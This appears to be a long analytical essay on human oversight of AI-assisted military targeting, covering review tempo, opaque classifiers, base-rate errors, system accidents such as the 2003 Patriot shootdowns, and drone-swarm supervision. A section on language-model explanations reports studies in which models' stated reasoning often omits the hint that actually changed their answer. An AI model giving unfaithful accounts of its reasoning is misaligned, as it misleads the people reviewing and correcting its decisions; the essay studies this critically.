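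Armies can rarely see how much review their rivals do, so each is tempted to assume the worst. This creates a real race even if the rivals have misjudged one another. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "We absolutely have to stay ahead", and he named targeting cycles among the uses of AI, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). His words are good evidence of what the Pentagon believes about competition, but a country that thinks it is ahead has some room to choose its pace.

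The fourth premise depends on staffing. Review becomes a bottleneck when the number of nominations grows but the number of reviewers doesn't. A force can respond by training more reviewers, nominating fewer targets, or making each review quicker without making it worse.

This last possibility leads to the most interesting reply to the argument, that faster analysis could give people more time to deliberate. Suppose a target will stay in place for six hours. If analysts need five hours to prepare the file, the reviewers have one hour left. If software prepares it in ten minutes, they have nearly six. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports the related claim that AI can reduce the mental burden on staff, but argues that room for deliberation shrinks once a force measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting.

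Both can be right, because commanders decide how to use the time saved. Suppose software assembles the evidence so well that a proper review takes ten minutes instead of thirty. Six reviewers can then review 36 targets an hour instead of 12, just as well as before. But if the same software also raises nominations from 12 an hour to 60, reviewers have only six minutes for each target. The quality of review holds only if nominations rise by no more than the factor by which the time needed for a proper review falls.

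So the competition argument justifies automatic defence against missiles, and it gives a commander some reason to hurry when a target is about to escape. It does not show that an army must rush decisions about targets such as warehouses, which it can still attack the next day.

### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass or amend bills, heard the case against machine speed. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), expressed concern about the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

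Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Critics at the hearing also warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The review budget supports this as a warning. Establishing whether it has already happened would require data on staffing and review times. The Pentagon is best placed to provide that data, but no Pentagon official was on the witness list.

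Americans for Responsible Innovation had made a stronger claim in April, that short decision windows and automation bias systematically turn a supervisor's oversight into rubber-stamping. This is likely when there are more target nominations than the staff can review. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because a force can avoid short windows by limiting its tempo, at least for targets that don't move.

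Slowing down would not solve every problem, though. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that these systems also narrow human judgment by replacing assessments that depend on context with numerical thresholds. An officer with an hour to check a target may still spend it deciding whether a score of 0.87 is high enough.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

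### Redesigning oversight for machine speed

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (War on the Rocks, 5 October 2026), Summers accepts much of the competition argument but draws a different conclusion. He argues that no military can keep its present form of oversight and also get the full advantage of AI. He calculates that a thousand strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds per decision. But he thinks abandoning oversight would be a strategic mistake, because restraint holds alliances together and maintains public support for a war. He concludes that governments should redesign oversight and agree now on which judgments must remain with humans.

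Summers's figure of 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes. It would be the time available for each decision only if one person or team made them all in turn. Twenty-one reviewers working in parallel could spend half an hour on each, so oversight breaks down at this tempo when there are too few reviewers. His broader point, that existing review processes were not built for such a tempo, still holds for any army that speeds up without adding reviewers.

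He proposes using AI for the checking as well. Software could find relevant precedents or warn that a strike would upset an ally. More ambitiously, a second AI could act as a "live red team" that attacks every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. He acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, that people tend to defer to sophisticated systems, and that software may already have selected the options a commander sees. He treats these as problems the design must address.

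A hypothetical day with 1,000 nominations, 20 of them wrong, shows when the red team would help. Reviewing each nomination for half an hour takes 500 hours and, if reviewers recognise 80% of the errors, stops 16 of them. Suppose the army has only 100 hours. If reviewers divide that time evenly, they have six minutes per target. If they recognise only 30% of the errors at that speed, they stop six. If a red team instead flags 200 nominations, including 15 of the 20 errors, reviewers can spend half an hour on each of those. At the 80% rate they stop 12 errors, twice as many in the same 100 hours.

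The result depends on whether the red team uses different evidence than the software it checks. If both rely on the same outdated map, the red team might flag only five of the errors. The reviewers would then stop four of them, fewer than if they had hurried through the whole list. An army that adopts Summers's plan should therefore give the red team its own sources and have people review a random sample of what it does not flag.

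Some considerations may never reach the red team. Summers describes a wanted commander in a compound who is a lawful target but is secretly in contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he is going. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser says whether it should go ahead. A red team could raise the talks only if someone had told it about them, and few governments would record a secret back channel in a targeting database.

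## Opacity: when the reasons for an output cannot be inspected

A system is opaque when its user cannot find out why it produced a given output. The opacity can come from the learned model itself, from data whose quality and origin the user cannot see, or from secrecy about how the makers built and tested the system. An officer with a whole day to check one target nomination can still miss an error if nobody can tell her why the software picked that building.

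### The model, the data and the secrecy

An engineer can read the rules of an ordinary program because somebody wrote them. To build an image classifier, developers instead give a training procedure a large set of labelled pictures, and it adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the classifier's outputs mostly match the labels. Anyone with access can print out the weights, but no single weight means "rocket" or "crate". Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque in practice if a particular user lacks the skill or time to understand it, and opaque in principle if nobody could, including its developers. They think virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

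Attempts to inspect what happens inside AI models have had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that turn a language model's internal activity into readable descriptions. A second AI model read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour. In one conversation, a model misstated what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses, and renaming two misleading parameters cut that to 1 in 30. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone, although similar tools had helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately planted quirks. The study covered language models, so it is only indirect evidence about image classifiers.

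An operator therefore can't find the model's reasons by inspecting it, but her staff can test it from outside by changing its inputs, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their edits. If the score drops sharply when the crates in a picture are covered, the crates contributed to the score. This testing takes a copy of the software, a technician and some hours, so it is best done in the weeks before an operation.

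Data can be opaque even to someone who understands the model. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, report that there is no transparency about military data sets and the assumptions in them. The paper is about algorithmic bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups than others. If the people who label "terrorist suspects" treat devout Muslims as extreme, the software will reproduce that assumption. Classifiers also tend to recognise rare things less well, so one trained on examples of ten thousand army lorries and forty school buses will probably be worse at recognising buses. Errors can also lead to more errors, because a system that keeps flagging men of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood can produce records that make the neighbourhood look more dangerous the next time.

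Although an operator cannot fix a training set, she can often find out how old an image is, where a phone record came from, and whether an independent source agrees. Developers could also tell her what the training set contained, and testers could report error rates by object type and region.

The third obstacle is secrecy. The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the use of opaque AI inside classified decision-making a "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that outsiders will find it harder to check the government, and that even the officials who make the decisions will not fully understand them. Secrecy also hampers independent researchers. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on educated guesswork about military systems, and says it is unclear how reliable Clearview AI's face recognition is, although the company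 has offered it to Ukraine.

Secrecy is the easiest of the three to remove, because it is a policy. A defence ministry can show operators the test results without publishing them. Deeks looks mainly to Congress and other overseers outside the unit, and to government lawyers, inspectors general and allies. She wants Congress to require reports on national security AI. These checks would help operators only if they received the findings.

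### What a confidence score leaves out

Software often gives a score instead of reasons. In a typical classifier, the last step converts raw totals into scores that add up to one across the possible labels, for example 0.87 for "rocket store" and 0.13 for "ordinary warehouse". An operator can use the scores to rank objects, since an object scored 0.87 fits the learned pattern better than one scored 0.60. The score can be read as a probability only if testers have confirmed that it is calibrated, meaning that about 87 of every 100 objects scored 0.87 turn out to be rocket stores.

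Even a calibrated score holds only for the conditions under which it was calibrated. The operator cannot tell from the score which features produced it, whether the picture is out of date, or whether the object resembles anything in the training data. A classifier with only two labels will divide its score between them even if the picture shows something that neither label covers, such as a school.

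Scores can still be useful. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. But people also trust high scores more, as they did in a study of 72 participants described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), and a high score can be badly misleading when real targets are rare.

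Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the targets and 95% of the other objects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 590 objects, of which only 95, or 16%, are targets. It makes few mistakes per object, but there are so many ordinary objects that those few mistakes outnumber the correct flags by five to one. If b is the share of real targets among the objects surveyed, then:

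P(target, if flagged) = 0.95b / (0.95b + 0.05(1 − b))

If 1% of the objects in an area are targets, 16% of the classifier's flags are correct. That share rises to 68% when 10% of the objects are targets, and to 95% when half are. A manufacturer that tests on equal numbers of targets and other objects can therefore truthfully report that 95% of flags were correct, even though about five in six flags will be wrong when the same classifier is used over a real town where 1% of objects are targets.

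Human review helps less than one might hope. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong flags and never reject a real target, they still approve 99 wrong objects along with the 95 real targets. Reviewing all the flags takes 295 hours at half an hour each.

The force can do better by searching only where other intelligence already suggests there are targets, which raises b. It can also require a second source. If that source is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the classifier's, it confirms about 90 of the 95 targets and 25 of the 495 other objects, so 78% of the confirmed objects are real targets. As with a red team, most of that gain disappears if both sources rely on the same evidence.

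### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Designers often respond to opacity by attaching an explanation to each output, such as a highlighted part of an image or a short paragraph of reasons. A useful explanation would make people follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. Recent experiments mostly find the first effect but not the second.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI system advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. When the advice came with explanations, people followed correct advice in 74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% without explanations. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish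 from chance. Overall accuracy rose slightly with explanations because people followed the advice more often and it was usually right.

The same experiment tested a display resembling military software that combines data from several sensors. Some participants also saw what the system concluded from the photographs alone and from the written specifications alone. They followed correct advice more often than the others (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). They trusted the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

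This would do more harm where most flags are wrong. If that display shifted reviewers' decisions on the 590 flags by the same amounts, they would accept about 5 more real targets and about 30 more wrong objects. Nobody knows whether trained analysts would react like car buyers. But an experiment in which the machine is usually right can make an explanation look more helpful than it would be in a search for rare targets.

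Marusich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, and colleagues tested better-written explanations and got much the same result. They had 320 people predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations meaningfully changed participants' accuracy, but they increased reliance on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong.

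Medical evidence on whether explanations help professionals is mixed. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the AI's estimate and 14.3 with an explanation added, but the last improvement was not statistically significant. Some clinicians did worse with explanations, although the group's confidence rose. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar result in a trial with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with a heatmap added.

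Some explanations do improve human judgment. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* reports a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted the relevant part of the X-ray, probably because they could look at the highlighted area and judge it for themselves. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment consistent with this, in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources encouraged people to accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. A targeting display should therefore probably take the reviewer to the original footage and its date rather than give a written explanation of why the building looks suspicious.

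### When a language model states its reasons

Language models can give reasons for anything on request, and armed forces are starting to use them to do this. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir's MetaConstellation platform combines data from satellites, radars and social media, and Palantir says that users can ask in plain English for clarification of its outputs. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the output.

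Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model then switches to C, the hint evidently mattered, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the answer, the worst model's reasoning mentioned it 39.7% of the time and the best model's 89.9%. An earlier study had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, though newer models have since replaced both. These rates are rough, because three ways of scoring the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young's keyword count also found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an officer who sees only the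 final answer would miss most of these acknowledgments.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer, here another AI model, predict its decision in a similar case. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

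Stated reasons therefore carry some information about a model, but not enough for a reviewer to rely on them without checking. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that unfaithful explanations become "a fabricated paper trail", which would mislead an inspector reading the logs after a mistaken strike to find out what to fix. Before a strike, a reviewer can still use the reasons as claims to verify. If they mention crates arriving on three nights, she can check the footage, and if the crates are there, they are evidence about the warehouse, whatever drove the output. She still won't know what the model ignored or how it will treat the next building.

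### Judgment about a system nobody can inspect

Wood and Rebera accept that many systems will stay opaque, but argue that people can still use them responsibly through practical judgment, the trained ability to see what matters in a situation without following a rule. Software may correctly identify an enemy soldier but fail to detect that he is bathing, which some soldiers would treat as a reason to hold fire. Wood and Rebera argue that people can apply the same judgment to the software. With experience, operators learn what a system does well and which signs show that it is near its limits, somewhat as they would get to know a new colleague.

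They also treat judgment as a finite resource that fatigue and overload use up. By default, a commander should not use an opaque system. She should consider it only when she would otherwise run out of judgment for decisions that matter, and when neither a more predictable system nor another person can take the load. She might then let a system intercept incoming missiles by itself so that she can focus on everything else. No one should deploy a system without at least a minimal understanding of it, and a superior should take the decision away from a subordinate who isn't fit to make it.

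The default against use is the strongest part of this account. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system, and it would be sensible even if intuition proved worthless.

The claim that operators can get to know an opaque system is less secure, because operators learn how a system behaves from feedback, which they may not get. The operator of a drone's tracking software sees within seconds when the tracker jumps to the wrong car, and after a few hundred hours she may well sense when it is about to. A reviewer of target nominations may never learn which of the buildings she approved were ordinary warehouses. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a small study that found people understand an AI system better when its errors are less random, and the errors of an opaque classifier can look random to its user. Wood and Rebera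 themselves also note that developers may retrain a system within weeks, and what an operator learned about the old version may then be wrong for the new one.

Nicolson and colleagues offer the account a little support. The clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, so they had some sense of what was useful to them. But there were only ten of them, they gave their opinions afterwards, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted who would benefit. An army that wants to rely on its operators' intuition could test it by checking whether experienced users catch more planted errors than newcomers do.

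One problem with treating judgment as a resource is that a tired commander has to assess her own tiredness. Wood and Rebera add that someone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should finish the day with almost no judgment left, since otherwise she delegated too much. That seems wrong in war, where a commander doesn't know when the day will end and needs to keep some judgment in reserve for an unexpected attack.

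### Is tested reliability enough?

Commanders already depend on people and weapons whose workings they cannot inspect. An officer can't observe a scout's reasoning, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out that the explanations human experts give often don't match how they reached their judgments. A pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile doesn't follow its signal processing either. In both cases people rely on the track record. Nicolson and colleagues cite researchers who think rigorous validation is a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. By this reasoning, people may not need to know how a classifier works if it has proved reliable in thorough trials.

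This argument is good when a system is used only in the conditions it was tested in, but a classifier can pass a test for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns of models that learn to rely on surgical staples, pen marks or quirks of a particular scanner because these happened to coincide with disease in the training images. Such a model also does well on test images from the same hospitals.

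A military classifier could go wrong in the same way. Suppose most of the rocket lorries in its training pictures had green tarpaulins, and the army then moves to a region where farmers also use green tarpaulins. If this raises the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 5% to 10%, the share of flags that are real targets falls from 16% to 9%, and the operator sees no difference on the screen. Bode and Bhila report a shortage of suitable training data for many military decisions, so mismatches like this are likely even if no enemy tries to create them.

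Missile seekers and scouts have this problem as well, but usually in a milder form. The designers of a heat seeker know that it follows heat, so they can list in advance much of what will fool it, such as flares, fires and the sun. In Wood and Rebera's terms, the seeker is opaque to the pilot in practice but not opaque in principle. A scout can say that he has never seen lorries like these, and his officer can question him. A classifier may give the same lorries a confidence score of 0.95, with no sign that they are unfamiliar. Engineers can add a separate alarm for unfamiliar images, but the alarm must be tested too.

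A good record may still be enough for a ship's missile-defence gun, which can be used in conditions close to those of its tests. Explanations may not solve the problem, since the experiments provide little evidence that explanations help people notice errors. The argument does show that an army should use an opaque system only in conditions like those of its tests, and should test it again before moving it to a new region.

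Secrecy further weakens the case for relying on tests, because a track record can reassure only people allowed to see it. An operator who is told that her software is "95% accurate", but not which objects it was tested on or what share of them were real targets, cannot tell whether 95 of every 100 flags are correct or only 16.

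## Complexity: when one person answers for many interacting machines

A system is complex when it has so many interacting parts that no one can foresee its behaviour by examining each part separately. For example, a classifier and a radar can each pass their tests, and the crew can know its drills, but together they can still shoot down the wrong aircraft. Complexity makes it harder for a person to check the system meaningfully, because they have to understand how the parts interact as well as how each one works. Armed forces now want one operator to direct many drones at once, which would add to this difficulty.

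### How working parts fail together

The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in nuclear plants and other hazardous technologies. In his theory, as Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarises it, a component failure accident follows a path the designers anticipated, such as a pump breaking and letting a tank run dry. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. Two properties make system accidents likely. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in unplanned or invisible ways. Tight coupling means that there is no slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called system accidents "normal" because a system with both properties will eventually have one, even if such accidents are rare.

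His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Paul Scharre describes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes.

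An American Patriot battery had a similar accident in Iraq on 2 April 2003. Its radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, so "ready" amounted to an order to fire. The operator either did not know this or had forgotten it. The interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it homed in on the jet. Without the false track, the auto-fire mode, the misunderstanding or the nearby jet, the pilot would probably have lived.

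Coincidences like this become likely with enough exposure. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the invasion, past sixty Patriot batteries, and an official task force estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. A fault that appears once in a million observations has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in two million. CNAS adds that identical machines share their flaws. A thousand drones with the same software may well all make the same mistake, which is unlikely among a thousand soldiers.

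Perrow's theory can also excuse negligence. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software, discusses a Patriot battery that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran in 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the battery's software had grown during long continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer that long without restarting it. The article concludes that this was not a "normal" accident, since people understood the cause and had a fix. That seems right, and an army should repair its known faults before it calls any accident inevitable. Still, the specialists misjudged how crews would use the machine, and testing a computer by itself does not correct that kind of mistake.

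### Why tests cannot cover every combination

Suppose ten conditions affect how a drone behaves, such as the weather, the light, the terrain, the strength of enemy jamming and the number of friendly aircraft nearby. If each condition has five possible states, the number of combinations is:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Testing every combination of ten conditions, each with five possible values, would take more than 18 years of continuous testing at one minute per combination. An eleventh condition would raise that to about 93 years. A group of ten drones has the same number of combinations if each drone can be searching, attacking, returning, damaged or out of contact, and changes in the weather would add more.

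Testers can catch many failures without trying every combination of conditions, because many failures depend on only one or two conditions, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of states. But the Patriot accident of 2 April required about four conditions to coincide. Covering every combination of four states takes at least 625 tests, and a set of forty tests covers at most 6% of those combinations.

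A computer can simulate ten million cases quickly, which solves the problem of time, but a simulation includes only the interactions its programmers thought of. The false missile track in 2003 may have arisen because units in the field had set up their radars in a non-standard way, in which case a simulation of the standard layout would not have produced it. According to CNAS, a complex system may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but nobody can confidently verify its behaviour in all of them, so its operators are unsure where it will fail.

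### How many machines can one person handle?

Roboticists estimate this with a measure called fan-out, which the computer scientist Dan Olsen and colleagues developed in the early 2000s:

fan-out ≈ neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to understand the machine's situation and give it new instructions. If a drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can handle 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones, because while each one flies unattended she has time to attend to the other four.

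If each drone instead needs a 60-second targeting check, she can handle 60/60 + 1 = 2 drones. To handle ten, she would need each drone to fly for nine minutes between checks.

| Neglect time | Drones per person, 15-second interaction | Drones per person, 60-second check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 21 | 6 |
| 9 minutes | 37 | 10 |

The review budget for nominated targets uses similar arithmetic to calculate how many reviewers a force needs. Fan-out overestimates how many drones one person can handle, because it assumes that the drones are alike and need attention in turn, and that the person switches between them instantly and never tires. If she needs five seconds to recall what the next drone was doing, each interaction takes 20 seconds and she can handle four drones instead of five.

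Drones also have to wait if they call at the same time. Suppose that the 60 and 15 seconds are averages and that both times vary randomly, following the exponential distribution often used in queueing models. With five drones, each drone then waits about 19 seconds on average before she turns to its call. Real waits could be longer, because drones that reach the same town together will tend to find possible targets together. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning manual tasks would take up only 9% to 31% of one person's time on average, but warns that such averages do not limit how many robots call at once.

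What a drone does while it waits for its operator matters more than how long it waits. A drone that holds fire until she answers may lose a target, but if it attacks unless she objects, there may be no check on the targets that came up while she was busy with another drone.

Measured fan-out varies a lot with the task. *Plan or not*, a 2014 study of a simulated search-and-rescue mission, found a fan-out of 1.66 with a robot that could not plan for itself and 2.30 with one that could. In an experiment by Olsen and Wood, described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a display for supervising inspection drones, found that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds and that taking manual control of one took about 38 seconds. If every interaction took that long, one pilot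 could handle about seven drones.

Dividing one person's attention among several machines can also make the machines perform worse. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided robots that had to push objects aside to reach something. Guiding four robots at once reduced the maximum operator time for twenty tasks from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots planned more slowly and succeeded less often.

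### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-documented attempt to go much further is OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm. One "swarm commander" wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a mix of small drones and ground robots through a mock town.

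The commander could point at a building and order surveillance of it, and software would choose nearby robots with suitable cameras and send them, so she did not steer the robots herself. Much of the mission followed a plan the team had written beforehand, and the commander triggered each phase when conditions seemed right. Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another system built for OFFSET, which let the user mark on a touchscreen where a group of rovers should spread out, without addressing any single rover.

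Sensors on the Fort Campbell commanders fed an algorithm that estimated their workload every five seconds. It classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. That is impressive, but the study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system, and the algorithm was trained on a different task. Other people swapped batteries and revived "neutralised" drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET team, which divided its human work into five roles and whose swarm commander did not operate the swarm.

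The exercise also left out the hardest part of targeting, which is telling fighters from civilians. Printed tags stood in for both, and the robots' cameras read the tags and matched them against a list. The result shows that one person can send a hundred robots around a town, but it gives little evidence about whether that person could check whom the robots were about to attack.

Laboratory work suggests that changes in swarm size matter too. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. When the swarm grew by eight drones between clips, people did worse than when the previous clip had also shown the larger number. When it shrank slightly, their accuracy hardly changed, but they still reported a high workload.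 Operators may therefore miss more when their swarm suddenly grows, and get little relief when it loses a few drones. The task involved only watching, which software can often do, so the study doesn't show how well people check targets.

Reports of armed trials in 2026 gave much less information about the operator. In a US test with live munitions, one soldier supervised three small strike drones attacking separate targets, according to Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026). He gave the group general orders, and the software was designed to keep each drone on its task if it lost contact with him. Swarm Aero (2026), an American manufacturer, announced that one operator using its software had directed seven kinds of air and sea craft at a Navy exercise in Florida, from finding targets to assessing the damage, and that all three live shots had hit. The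 announcement gives no workload figures, and three shots are far too few to estimate an error rate. Hits also show only that the weapons struck what the system aimed at.

The Russian state company Rostec says it has tested ten loitering munitions under one operator, as Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công* reports. One munition finds the target and shares the coordinates, the operator confirms the target, and all ten attack. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя* describes a test by the American firm Shield AI in which the operator had less control. The team loaded only a general plan before take-off, and the software reassigned targets between drones in flight without human involvement. Both accounts come from the developers.

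The British Army has spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight drones that soldiers command as a group, according to Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory, which has not given figures for workload or mistakes. The Pentagon may publish more useful findings from its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a competition to build software with which one operator can direct a mixed fleet. The competition tests whether each entry reduces the operator's workload, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that results will follow when it ends. But a low workload could mean either that the software helps operators check targets or that it no longer prompts them to. Planting wrong targets in the trials would show which is the case.

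### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

A drone operator usually receives a target that has already passed through several systems and people. For example, one program might match a phone to a wanted commander, a second might place the phone in a farmhouse, and a third might nominate the farmhouse for attack. An analyst then reads the nomination, a lawyer reviews it, a weapons specialist chooses the munition, and the operator sends the drones. If the phone now belongs to the commander's cousin, any of these four people could in theory find out.

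But each of them has a different job. The lawyer assesses whether a strike on the commander would be lawful, and assumes that the commander is there. The weapons specialist works out the blast, and relies on the lawyer's conclusion. By the time the target reaches the operator's map, it looks as if someone has verified it. Everyone has behaved reasonably, since no one can redo all the earlier work, but nobody may have checked who owns the phone.

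Suppose each of the four would catch half of such errors if they worked independently. Only one error in sixteen, about 6%, would get past them all. If each relied on the others and caught only a tenth, about 66% would get through, even though the written procedure would still have four checks.

The other fatal Patriot error of 2003 partly fits this pattern. On 24 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A separate system for recognising friendly aircraft should have caught the error but failed. The operator accepted the classification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. The recognition system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the official task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. This is one accident involving two machines and an operator, so it is only weak evidence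 about longer chains, but it shows that three safeguards can give little protection when one has a known fault and another, the operator, defers to the machine.

Language models could make such chains longer. Hehir describes a possible case in which a model invents some of the facts in an intelligence assessment, the assessment feeds into a targeting recommendation, the recommendation is approved within seconds, and a drone swarm attacks. After the invented facts, no other unusual failure would be needed.

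The easiest remedy is to attach to each target a record of who checked which fact, when and against what source, so that the operator's screen shows "nobody has confirmed who uses this phone". Keeping the record would slow the work a little, and people might fill it in mechanically. An army could also deliberately give operators overlapping responsibilities. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a study with 28 participants and eight robots, found that strict specialisation was not the best arrangement and that some overlap seemed to give operators flexibility and more trust in one another. In targeting, that trust could lead one person to accept another's conclusion without checking it, so the second person should form a view before seeing the first person's conclusion.

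### What restores control, and what it costs

Supporters of swarms reply that one person should command the group rather than manage a hundred machines individually, just as a general doesn't manage each soldier. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* that AI can considerably ease the limits on how many units one commander can direct, as automation already does in missile defence, and can shrink headquarters staffs by taking over some of their functions. This is plausible for moving and coordinating machines. But some of those staff check targets, and a force that automates their work also needs to replace those checks.

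How much judgment an operator can exercise over a group of weapons depends on what her command covers. In Rostec's account, the operator confirms one target for the whole group. If she has a minute, she can check that target as carefully as she would for a single missile, although in a group of ten a mistake sends ten warheads to the wrong place. If the same minute covers ten drones with ten different targets, she has six seconds for each. If she only names an area and a type of target, she decides no more than the user of an autonomous weapon does. CNAS illustrates the loss of judgment about specific targets by comparing two anti-radar weapons. The user of an American HARM missile has to launch it at a known or likely radar, so she can consider whether that radar is in a town. The Israeli Harpy can stay in the air and search for more than two and a half hours, so its user can only weigh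 the general harm of attacking radars in the search area.

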